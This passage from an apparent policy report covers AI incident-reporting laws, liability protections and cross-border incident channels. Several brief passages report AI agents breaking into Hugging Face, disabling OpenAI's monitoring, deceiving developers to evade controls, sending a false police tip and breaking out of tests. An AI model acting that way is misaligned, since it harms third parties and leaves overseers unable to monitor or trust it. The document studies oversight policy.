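This gap is evidence for both sides. If fear of a lawsuit kept more than 50 incidents from the public, a protected channel might have brought them out earlier. But the state learned the higher figure by using its legal powers to investigate, without offering protection. OpenAI may also have had innocent reasons for the difference. The 80 incidents were not all successful attacks, and some may have been too minor to publish or still under review.

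Other developers' responses will be better evidence. If they publish fewer incident reports after November, the argument that fear discourages reporting will look stronger. OpenAI told Associated Press that it would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office, but as a defendant it has good reason to say so.

### What the present rules demand

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, only a promise to notify a US agency when a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. A year later, developers face a mix of voluntary commitments, state laws and federal demands.

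| Rule | Who receives the report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
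| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new state office that also enforces the law | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | State authorities | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| White House Accord | No government recipient; auditors and company boards review controls | None for incidents | None for incidents |
| Super Intelligence Force process | Federal officials | "Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" | Immediate, according to the task force; written process still in preparation |

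#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report need not include the root cause. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

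OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires the kinds of harm listed above, and the break-in arguably caused none of them. The Commission has said in guidance that cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidance isn't binding.

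This is discouraging for a company considering a voluntary notice, because OpenAI may have done more than it was required to and been investigated as a result. But the AI Office complained that it had received too little information, and a regulator that accepts any notice without question will learn only what the sender chooses to include.

#### California

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

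- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

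A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. This is consistent with the definition, because although OpenAI lost control of its agents, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring come closer to fitting the deception category, but someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the known breakouts has clearly met the standard.

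SB 53 already gives incident reports some protection. The emergency office that receives them is separate from the attorney general, who enforces the law. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary. But the law gives no immunity to those who send reports. It also protects only the reports that developers file, and the reporting threshold so far excludes the incidents most worth studying.

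Newsom's panel would shorten the reporting period from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of reportable incidents. A shorter period would make little difference on its own. The 15-day rule did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and a 48-hour rule would not have covered it either.

#### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share California's weakness because they use essentially the same definition. New York also puts monitoring and enforcement in a single office, an arrangement similar to the FAA's in 1975. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

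Matias and Zhang raise two other problems that insulation can't solve. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, other people run it on their own machines, so the developer may never learn of an incident. They therefore want reporting duties along the whole supply chain. They also warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. A developer might then unknowingly file a false report.

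Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so they don't limit how long an incident can go undetected. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Police complained about the delay, but most of it came before a deadline based on discovery would have begun to run.

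The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties on a developer once its training run exceeds a set amount of computing power, regardless of the developer's revenue. The LessWrong forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* supports this because an earlier draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

#### The White House Accord

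Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have its board review the results.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to aim for a board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the four layers requires incident reporting. An auditor might discover an incident that the company had missed or kept quiet, but the Accord does not clearly oblige the auditor to tell anyone outside the company.

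### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

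Within a week, the task force was calling incident reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News), which relays an Axios report, says the announcement named no penalty and no way to check compliance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

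At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Michael to design the process. The White House said it would develop ways for laboratories to provide "early warnings and systemized notifications". It also announced a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as members, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, Clayton said in an interview that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and called for candid dialogue between companies and government, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports.

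It is hard to combine candid incident reporting with enforcement. NASA could promise pilots that their reports wouldn't reach an enforcer, and the FAA adopted a regulation to support that promise. In the AI case, the chair of an enforcement agency helps lead the body designing the reporting line, and the public accounts mention neither a limit on how officials may use a report nor a procedure for removing names. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration in October as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

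There are good reasons to involve the Defense Department. It can handle classified information and has technical staff who can act on a warning about a cyberweapon or a biological threat. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that states may need the capacity to neutralise threats from AI systems as well as track them. NASA never had to do anything comparable. If a developer discovers that its model can disable a power grid, a confidential database that publishes lessons months later would be a poor first place to report it.

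But the Pentagon also buys AI systems and has uses for offensive ones. A report that explains how an agent broke into a well-defended network is both a warning and a description of a capability that a military might want. A developer could worry that its report would lead to a request for the model. It could also worry about its contracts if the department is a customer.

Control by a political task force creates a different risk. The president can dismiss its leaders at will, and AI was a volatile issue in the November elections. An official could release a report to embarrass a company that had criticised the administration, or withhold one that would embarrass an ally. There is no evidence that either has happened. But a reporting line has to work before anything goes wrong, and a company can judge it only by its rules and who runs it.

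Moving the line to a technical agency might not be enough to separate it from politics. The federal centre that tests advanced models, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, however, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report's sources saw this as a threat to the centre's independence.

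#### The November offer of relief

The task force had changed its tone by its meeting on 12 November. Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reports from AI developers. Members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

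Accounts differ on who would get liability relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says that the task force asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI attack. The administration's statement, as CNA relays it, better fits Geller's version, under which Hugging Face would get relief and OpenAI would not.

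Either version falls well short of a safe harbour. The task force was encouraging agencies to hold back, and an agency can change its mind or let the 12 months run out. The request also can't bind a state or a private plaintiff, and California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

Still, the official whom Bloomberg quoted said that members of the task force thought the existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing important information. After a month of threats, the administration had accepted the central claim in the argument for insulation. That opinion is more credible from officials who want reports than from a company that would have to file them.

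### Independent investigation and the Forum's warning

GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, starts from a different complaint. Outsiders learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the developers' own announcements. Existing reporting laws had done little to bring them to light. GovAI makes seven proposals:

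- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

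*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the gap soon after OpenAI's disclosure and called for better information-sharing requirements.

Independent investigation matters because a developer's own account is limited. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI finds that such voluntary inquiries have produced concrete lessons, but that their narrow scope left important questions open. According to CalMatters, a METR employee told the California Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. Newsom's panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, which would prevent developers from choosing more lenient ones.

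The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, warns that sharing should not trigger a duty to report and prefers to keep reporting of most near misses voluntary. It also wants the companies that would have to report to help write the definitions. These companies know which events they can detect from their logs, but they would also be helping to decide what they must report.

Careful drafting can settle part of this disagreement. A law could provide that a message to the Forum does not count as a report to the government, but that the developer must still report the underlying event to the government whenever it meets the legal criteria. A developer would then gain nothing by withholding the event from the Forum, because its duty to the government would be the same either way.

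The conflict is harder to remove for near misses. The duty to report would begin when the developer becomes aware of the event, and a message to competitors is good proof of awareness. Suppose an engineer tells the Forum on Monday about a strange episode that might be a near miss. If the company later decides that it was one, a regulator could use Monday's message to show that the report came late. Lawyers would therefore want to review every message first, and the Forum would lose the quick, tentative warnings that are probably its greatest advantage. A law could address this by pausing the reporting deadline for a few weeks once the message is sent, though the government might then receive reports later.

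*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and public reports. US aviation already works roughly like this. Accidents go to an investigator with legal powers, while near misses can be reported to NASA with protection for the reporter. In a similar system for AI, the Hugging Face break-in would go to the investigator and the May message board to the body that takes protected reports. GovAI's proposal would also make it mandatory to report near misses. Companies would then depend much more on its safe harbour, because they couldn't decline to take part.

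IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests adding something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as they participated in good faith. Unlike a safe harbour, a bond makes developers lose money if they don't report incidents, but someone has to detect the unreported incidents before withholding the money.

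GovAI's call for a pilot is useful because nobody has measured how much protection changes what AI developers report. A state could offer a safe harbour for near misses for two years and require participants to preserve their test logs. Independent auditors could then search a sample of those logs, count the near misses each developer had not reported, and compare the counts with those for developers that had no protection.

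## Whether technical channels survive conflict between states

AI developers have little experience keeping a technical channel open while their governments are in dispute. Cybersecurity teams and nuclear operators have tried for decades, with mixed results.

Insulation between states can be judged by four tests:

- Separate contact points: engineers can reach their counterparts without going through diplomats or leaders.
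- A technical mandate: the people who run the channel diagnose and fix problems, and don't also spy, prosecute or assign blame.
- Membership that doesn't follow foreign policy: a team keeps its place when its government falls out with the others.
- No law that hands shared information to the state: a team can receive a warning without having to pass it to its government.

Separate contacts and stable membership keep a channel's messages going through, and its mandate and the law affect what happens to the information in them. A channel can pass all four tests on paper and still stop carrying messages, so its record under strain matters more than its design.

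The people who run these channels report problems that the tests are meant to catch. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, draws on interviews and surveys with the national response teams (CERTs) of twelve countries, including Russia, Canada and Japan. It describes lack of trust as a problem everywhere, but worse across borders. A state may refuse to cooperate with a country whose foreign policy it opposes, or a team may hold back for national security reasons. Some teams share information only in return for something, or answer a request for help only once the incident has reached their own networks. The brief doesn't report how often any of this happens.

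### The American and Russian lines of 2013

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three separate communication lines for cyber incidents. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* explains who would use each one and why.

| Line | Who is at each end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Response teams | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart | Regular exchange of technical signs of malware that seems to come from the other country |
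| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The US State Department and the Russian defence ministry, staffed day and night since the Cold War | Formal questions about an incident of national concern |
| Direct voice line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Managing a crisis |

The design passes the test of separate contact points, because an engineer with a malware sample would not have to use the same line as an official with a threat. But one working group under a presidential commission was to oversee all three lines. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* shows that White House and Security Council officials chaired the group's first session, in November 2013. They discussed how to put the lines into practice, as well as crime, defence and the proper behaviour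 of states, and agreed to meet regularly.

The line between the response teams may not have been working at first. The two presidents said in their joint statement, kept by the American Presidency Project, that they "have established" it, but the American fact sheet said only that the two countries were arranging for their teams to share information. A few months after the November meeting, Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States suspended the presidential commission and, with it, the working group.

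The best-known use of the lines was political. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about cyber interference in the American election. Press accounts at the time said the message went over the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Either way, the two governments could still exchange a warning two and a half years after Russia annexed Crimea. It is much less clear whether the warning had any effect in Moscow.

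The messages sent through the channel became part of the dispute. In December 2019 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told reporters in Washington that Moscow had offered to publish the messages both sides sent between October 2016 and January 2017, and that the Americans had refused. Russia wanted to use them to show that it had answered the accusations. The channel met one condition of insulation because it kept working, but one party was trying to use its contents for another purpose.

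A later channel, the talks between cyber experts that Biden and Putin started in 2021, fared worse. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an official of Russia's Security Council said that Washington had closed it. This is one side's account, but it fits the general collapse in relations.

Much less is public about what the response teams sent each other. Each team was supposed to tell the other about malicious code that appeared to come from the other's territory. If the other government had written the code, it would learn from the warning that the code had been detected and needed changing, and no rule could remove this problem. Since 2018 Russia's national coordination centre for computer incidents has belonged to the FSB, the country's main domestic security service, so an American engineer who warns the centre is in effect warning the FSB.

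Britain has made the same mistake as Russia, if it is one. In a 2022 speech, Serge Droz, a longtime leader of the response teams' global association, criticised Britain for placing its national team within its intelligence services. According to *Global Incident Response* (Droz, 2022), those services had hacked the Belgian telephone company Belgacom, and foreign teams asked why they should talk to the British team. A team staffed entirely by honest engineers can still fail the mandate test because of who employs them.

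### The UN directory of 2024

In May 2024 the United Nations opened a worldwide directory of contact points for cyber incidents. Each participating state can name a diplomatic and a technical contact. UN members, including Russia and the United States, had approved the plan by consensus in July 2023, during the war in Ukraine. More than 100 states have joined the directory since it opened.

The directory passes the membership test because any UN member can take part and no majority can remove a member. It also separates the two kinds of contact. But each government chooses its technical contact and the law that person works under, so the directory can't ensure that the contact's mandate is technical or prevent information from reaching the state.

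Dominioni and Hinkel put the share of states with a national response team at 96% in Europe, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. They also list a lack of contact between national teams and their own foreign ministries as an obstacle to cooperation. This limits how far technical channels should be insulated from politics. If a technical contact learns that an intrusion is an accident, somebody has to tell the diplomats before they accuse the other country of an attack. The technical and diplomatic channels need separate purposes, but the people who run them in each country need to know how to reach each other.

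The publicly recorded uses of the channel are mainly tests and exercises. The UN secretariat periodically sends messages to check that contacts reply. A reply shows that the address works, which is useful to know before a crisis, but it is little evidence of whether a state would use the channel to admit that its own system had caused harm.

### FIRST and the suspensions

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is the closest thing to a worldwide professional association for this work. Computer specialists founded it in 1990 after the Wank worm. Its members, which include national teams, universities and companies, meet at conferences, run working groups and exchange information about attacks. Droz says that much of the value comes from members knowing each other personally. Teams that have worked together can start responding to a crisis without first arranging contracts.

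FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, has a technical mandate, and its members talk to one another without going through diplomats. Teams from rival states belonged to it for almost three decades. It then suspended members twice in three years because of conflict between states. It suspended Huawei in 2019 after the United States imposed export restrictions on the company, and it suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

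#### Huawei in 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment, and 68 foreign affiliates on its Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019). The list restricts exports of American goods, software and technology to named organisations. FIRST is a non-profit based in North Carolina, according to its *Annual Report 2019-2020* (2020), so American export rules apply to it directly. It suspended Huawei in September 2019 on legal advice.

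Huawei lost access to the working groups in which members discuss threats, and to an automated system for sharing information on malware. Fierce Network, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that this could also make it harder for the company to fix flaws in its own systems. That would harm the people using its equipment, and according to TechNode (2019), a vast number of users could be at risk. Some were in the United States, where rural phone companies still ran Huawei networks.

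FIRST said it regretted the decision and would work with Huawei and the US government to resolve it. In its annual report, it complained that export restrictions and sanctions had forced it to suspend "teams in good standing", meaning members that had not broken its rules or misused what they received.

The American government had foreseen part of the problem. Its temporary licence let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in Huawei's own equipment under certain conditions, and in 2020 the Commerce Department made a narrow version of this permission permanent. But FIRST's members also discuss attackers, tools and other companies' products, and a lawyer could not easily be sure that the exception covered every conversation in a working group.

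Huawei did not return to FIRST. The directory of TF-CSIRT, the European community of response teams, listed Huawei's product security team as a non-member of FIRST from 2 September 2019, in an entry last changed in November 2025. The same entry shows that the team joined an African and Islamic network of response teams in January 2021. TF-CSIRT rejected the team's application for European accreditation in December 2024. Huawei therefore still has peers to talk to, but fewer in the countries that suspect it of spying.

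#### Russia and Belarus in 2022

A month after the invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. According to Droz, sanctions left it no choice. He took no position on whether they were right, but he compared incident responders to medical supplies, which governments usually exempt from sanctions.

Vague rules made matters worse. Sanctions and export controls restricted the transfer of "technology" to Russia, and Droz says lawyers will count everything as technology, including a sample of malware. He argues that the rules, read literally, would require an engineer to get an export licence before sending a malicious file to a friend abroad. An association with volunteers in a hundred countries can't have a lawyer review every message, so a blanket suspension was the safe course.

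The suspension covered very different organisations. CovertAction Magazine, an outlet hostile to Western policy, lists among those suspended the Russian central bank's response team, the national team RU-CERT, centres run by the security company Kaspersky, and several commercial firms. A bank's security team would raise different concerns from a company that supplies the military, but both lost their membership because of their nationality.

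Kaspersky (2022), which had an obvious interest in the matter, objected that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust" and hurt the whole profession. Droz, who had no such interest, argued that Kaspersky was the only serious antivirus company that investigated hacking by the American government, so excluding it would leave the remaining members less able to see such hacking.

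Sanctions had obstructed incident response before. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates web browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and created a false one for Google. Germany's national team noticed an Iranian user's post asking about a browser warning and told its Dutch colleagues, who worked with Google, Microsoft and others to contain the damage without any of them needing a contract. Nearly all the victims seem to have been Iranians whose email someone wanted to read, yet they were the only people left out of the response. Droz says that most Western teams would have run into legal trouble by talking to them.

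The European record gives some reason to doubt that FIRST would have kept its Russian members if the law had allowed it. The TF-CSIRT entry for RU-CERT lists its accreditation as suspended, with the date 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion and several weeks before Kaspersky announced its own suspension from FIRST. The entry gives no reason, and European sanctions were arriving that week, but a community that acted so fast had probably also lost confidence in its Russian colleagues. Droz said that trust in them was lower than in German or British teams, but that the teams worked together anyway.

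The association has kept growing without the suspended teams. SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports that the association had more than 530 member teams in 2020 and over 820 by January 2026, in more than 110 countries. These numbers don't measure the harm the suspensions did. That harm would appear in a case where an attack passed through Russian computers and nobody in the West knew whom to call, and such cases rarely leave a public record.

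### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 persuaded nuclear power station operators that an accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. In May 1989, during the Cold War, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They modelled it partly on the institute that American operators had set up after the Three Mile Island accident.

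WANO sends teams of engineers from other plants to inspect a member's station for a couple of weeks. The team reports to the operator in confidence. Members also report unusual events, and the association passes on the lessons. WANO has a head office in London and began with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. The Moscow centre mostly served operators of Soviet-designed reactors, including Ukraine's.

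In March 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear station in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Russia later assigned it to a company of its own, while Energoatom, the Ukrainian operator, maintained that it still held the licence. Energoatom could no longer use a confidential exchange run from Moscow, so it moved to the Paris centre. The Russian operators stayed in the association, and the Moscow centre kept reviewing plants.

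This is the most encouraging of the precedents. A member that could not work with another could move to a different centre, so the association did not have to expel anyone. It kept operators from both Ukraine and Russia, although their engineers lost the direct contact that a shared centre had given them.

WANO survived partly because Western governments left most nuclear trade with Russia out of their sanctions for years after the invasion. Many of their power stations depended on Russian fuel and parts. Sanctions therefore posed a much milder legal problem for a nuclear association than for FIRST. It is hard to know whether WANO's design or this dependence mattered more. If Europe had been able to do without Russian fuel, the Moscow centre might well have been cut off.

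The association also had little power over the most dangerous case, the plant at Zaporizhzhia. It could not decide who the rightful operator was, and it needs an operator's invitation to conduct a peer review. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members are governments, negotiated access in September 2022 and has kept inspectors there since. When soldiers control a plant, political negotiation has to secure access before engineers can use technical channels.

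### China's vulnerability rules and Log4j

In September 2021 China brought in rules on how companies and researchers handle flaws in software and network equipment. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry passes the report to China's national response team and to a centre under the police ministry. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except to the product's maker.

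On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, the computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba, privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j. Apache is an American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j, a small piece of software that an enormous number of other programs use to keep records. The flaw let an attacker take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. The volunteers prepared a fix, and the flaw became public on 9 December.

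Alibaba had acted correctly by the usual standards of the profession, but the ministry was displeased. It said it had learned of the flaw from others on 9 December, and later that month it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from the ministry's partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. According to Droz, the government's complaint was that Alibaba should have told it first.

Alibaba may not have broken the rules. The rules expressly let anyone who finds a flaw tell the product's maker, which here was Apache. The two-day deadline applies to a company's own products, and the rules only encourage those who find flaws in other people's software to notify the ministry. Alibaba did use Log4j in its services, which may have been the ministry's argument. The penalty was the loss of official partnership, which an authority can impose without proving a violation. Other Chinese companies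 could see that following the letter of the exception might not protect them.

The channel between the engineers worked in this case. Apache received the warning, fixed the flaw and credited the finder. But an engineer at a Chinese company now has a reason to notify the ministry at the same time or earlier, so a foreign maker can no longer assume that it will know about a flaw before a government does. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j in 2022, worried that China's rules could give its government early knowledge of serious flaws before a fix existed.

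China's government would answer that it needs this information to protect Chinese networks, and other governments also claim such information. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify authorities within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Droz points out that Britain has a published procedure for deciding whether its agencies will tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for their own use. China's rule is broader than the European one because it also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Unlike Britain's procedure, which concerns flaws that its own agencies know about, China's rule takes the information from private companies.

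### Sanctions, legal duties and lost trust

The precedents failed different tests, and the thing that broke each channel was usually outside its design.

| | Separate contacts | Technical mandate | Membership apart from foreign policy | No law handing contents to the state | Main source of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian response teams | Held on paper | Doubtful; political officials oversaw the line | Only two governments took part | Failed; both teams belonged to the state | Lost trust after Crimea |
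| UN directory | Held | Each state decides | Held | Each state decides | None visible; little record of use |
| FIRST | Held | Held | Failed in 2019 and 2022 | Depends on each member's country | Sanctions and export law |
| WANO | Held | Held | Mostly held | Doubtful; some members are state companies | Lost trust between Russia and Ukraine |
| Alibaba and Apache | Held | Held | No membership involved | Failed | A domestic duty to inform the state |

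Sanctions law did the most visible harm and is also the easiest problem to fix. FIRST's lawyers were cautious because the rules were broad and the penalties severe, though nobody in Washington seems to have intended to stop engineers from exchanging malware samples. A government can fix this by writing an exemption for incident response that is clear enough for a cautious lawyer to rely on. The permission for Huawei shows that the United States will do so when its own networks are at stake, and the treatment of nuclear trade shows the same for Europe.

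A domestic legal duty to give the government access to messages is harder to notice than the closure of a channel, because the messages keep arriving. The sender has to assume that a government is reading them. Only that government can change the law, and it may want the law precisely because it provides this access.

Lost trust is the hardest problem to fix with rules. UN members agreed in 2015 that states should not attack one another's response teams or use their own to attack others, but the norm is voluntary, and it can't make an engineer in Kyiv confide in one in Moscow. WANO's regional centres suggest the more modest aim of letting a member stop dealing with a particular counterpart without leaving the exchange.

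An AI sharing body would face all of these problems, some of them in a worse form. If it were based in the United States, as FIRST is, American export law could force it to remove a Chinese member overnight. An exemption would also be harder to write. A warning about a software flaw can usually be separated from the technology itself, but an account of how an AI agent broke out of a test may reveal how capable the model is and how its developer trained it, which is what export controls on advanced AI are meant to protect.

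Each country's domestic law would matter too. A Chinese developer warned of a flaw in its own model would probably have to tell the ministry within two days. If the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate incident reports becomes binding, a Chinese engineer who warned an American laboratory would have to expect a Pentagon official to see the message. Governments could obtain these warnings without breaking any promise, because developers would only be obeying domestic law.

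AI control incidents should in one respect be easier for states to discuss than malware. If an agent acts without anyone's instructions, the other government is not the attacker, and a warning doesn't alert a spy that he has been caught. Both countries may want to know how to stop the agent. But the side that suffers the intrusion can't know at first that nobody ordered it, and a state that did order an attack would have good reason to blame a runaway agent. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 would have to carry such claims between governments with little reason to believe each other. A developer's message is more convincing if it comes with logs that foreign engineers can check, but the developer, its lawyers and its government would be more reluctant to send those logs than anything else.

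## The US-China incident channel and other cross-border proposals

On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for agreed protocols on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up an incident channel.

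Each government published its own account. The American one, quoted in War on the Rocks, announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, was almost the same but used "AI" throughout, although the White House said the leaders had agreed on "SI". China also said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. Neither account repeated the New York proposal's limit to national security incidents.

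The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The channel therefore rests on two parallel announcements, with no way to enforce them or verify compliance. War on the Rocks calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous. Governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

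### The November meetings

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and the two sides would have a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models.

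Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their main result on AI was about its military use. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If a human helped decide to start an operation, an AI system that then picked targets by itself might satisfy the narrow version but break the broad one. Even the narrow version goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

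VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". None of these accounts describes any progress on the incident channel.

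The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the planned dialogue would follow on 27 November. As of early December, neither government seems to have said publicly whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### A safety channel inside trade talks

China's commerce ministry says the first dialogue, in September, took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. An official who receives an alert about a runaway agent could therefore be negotiating tariffs with the person who sent it.

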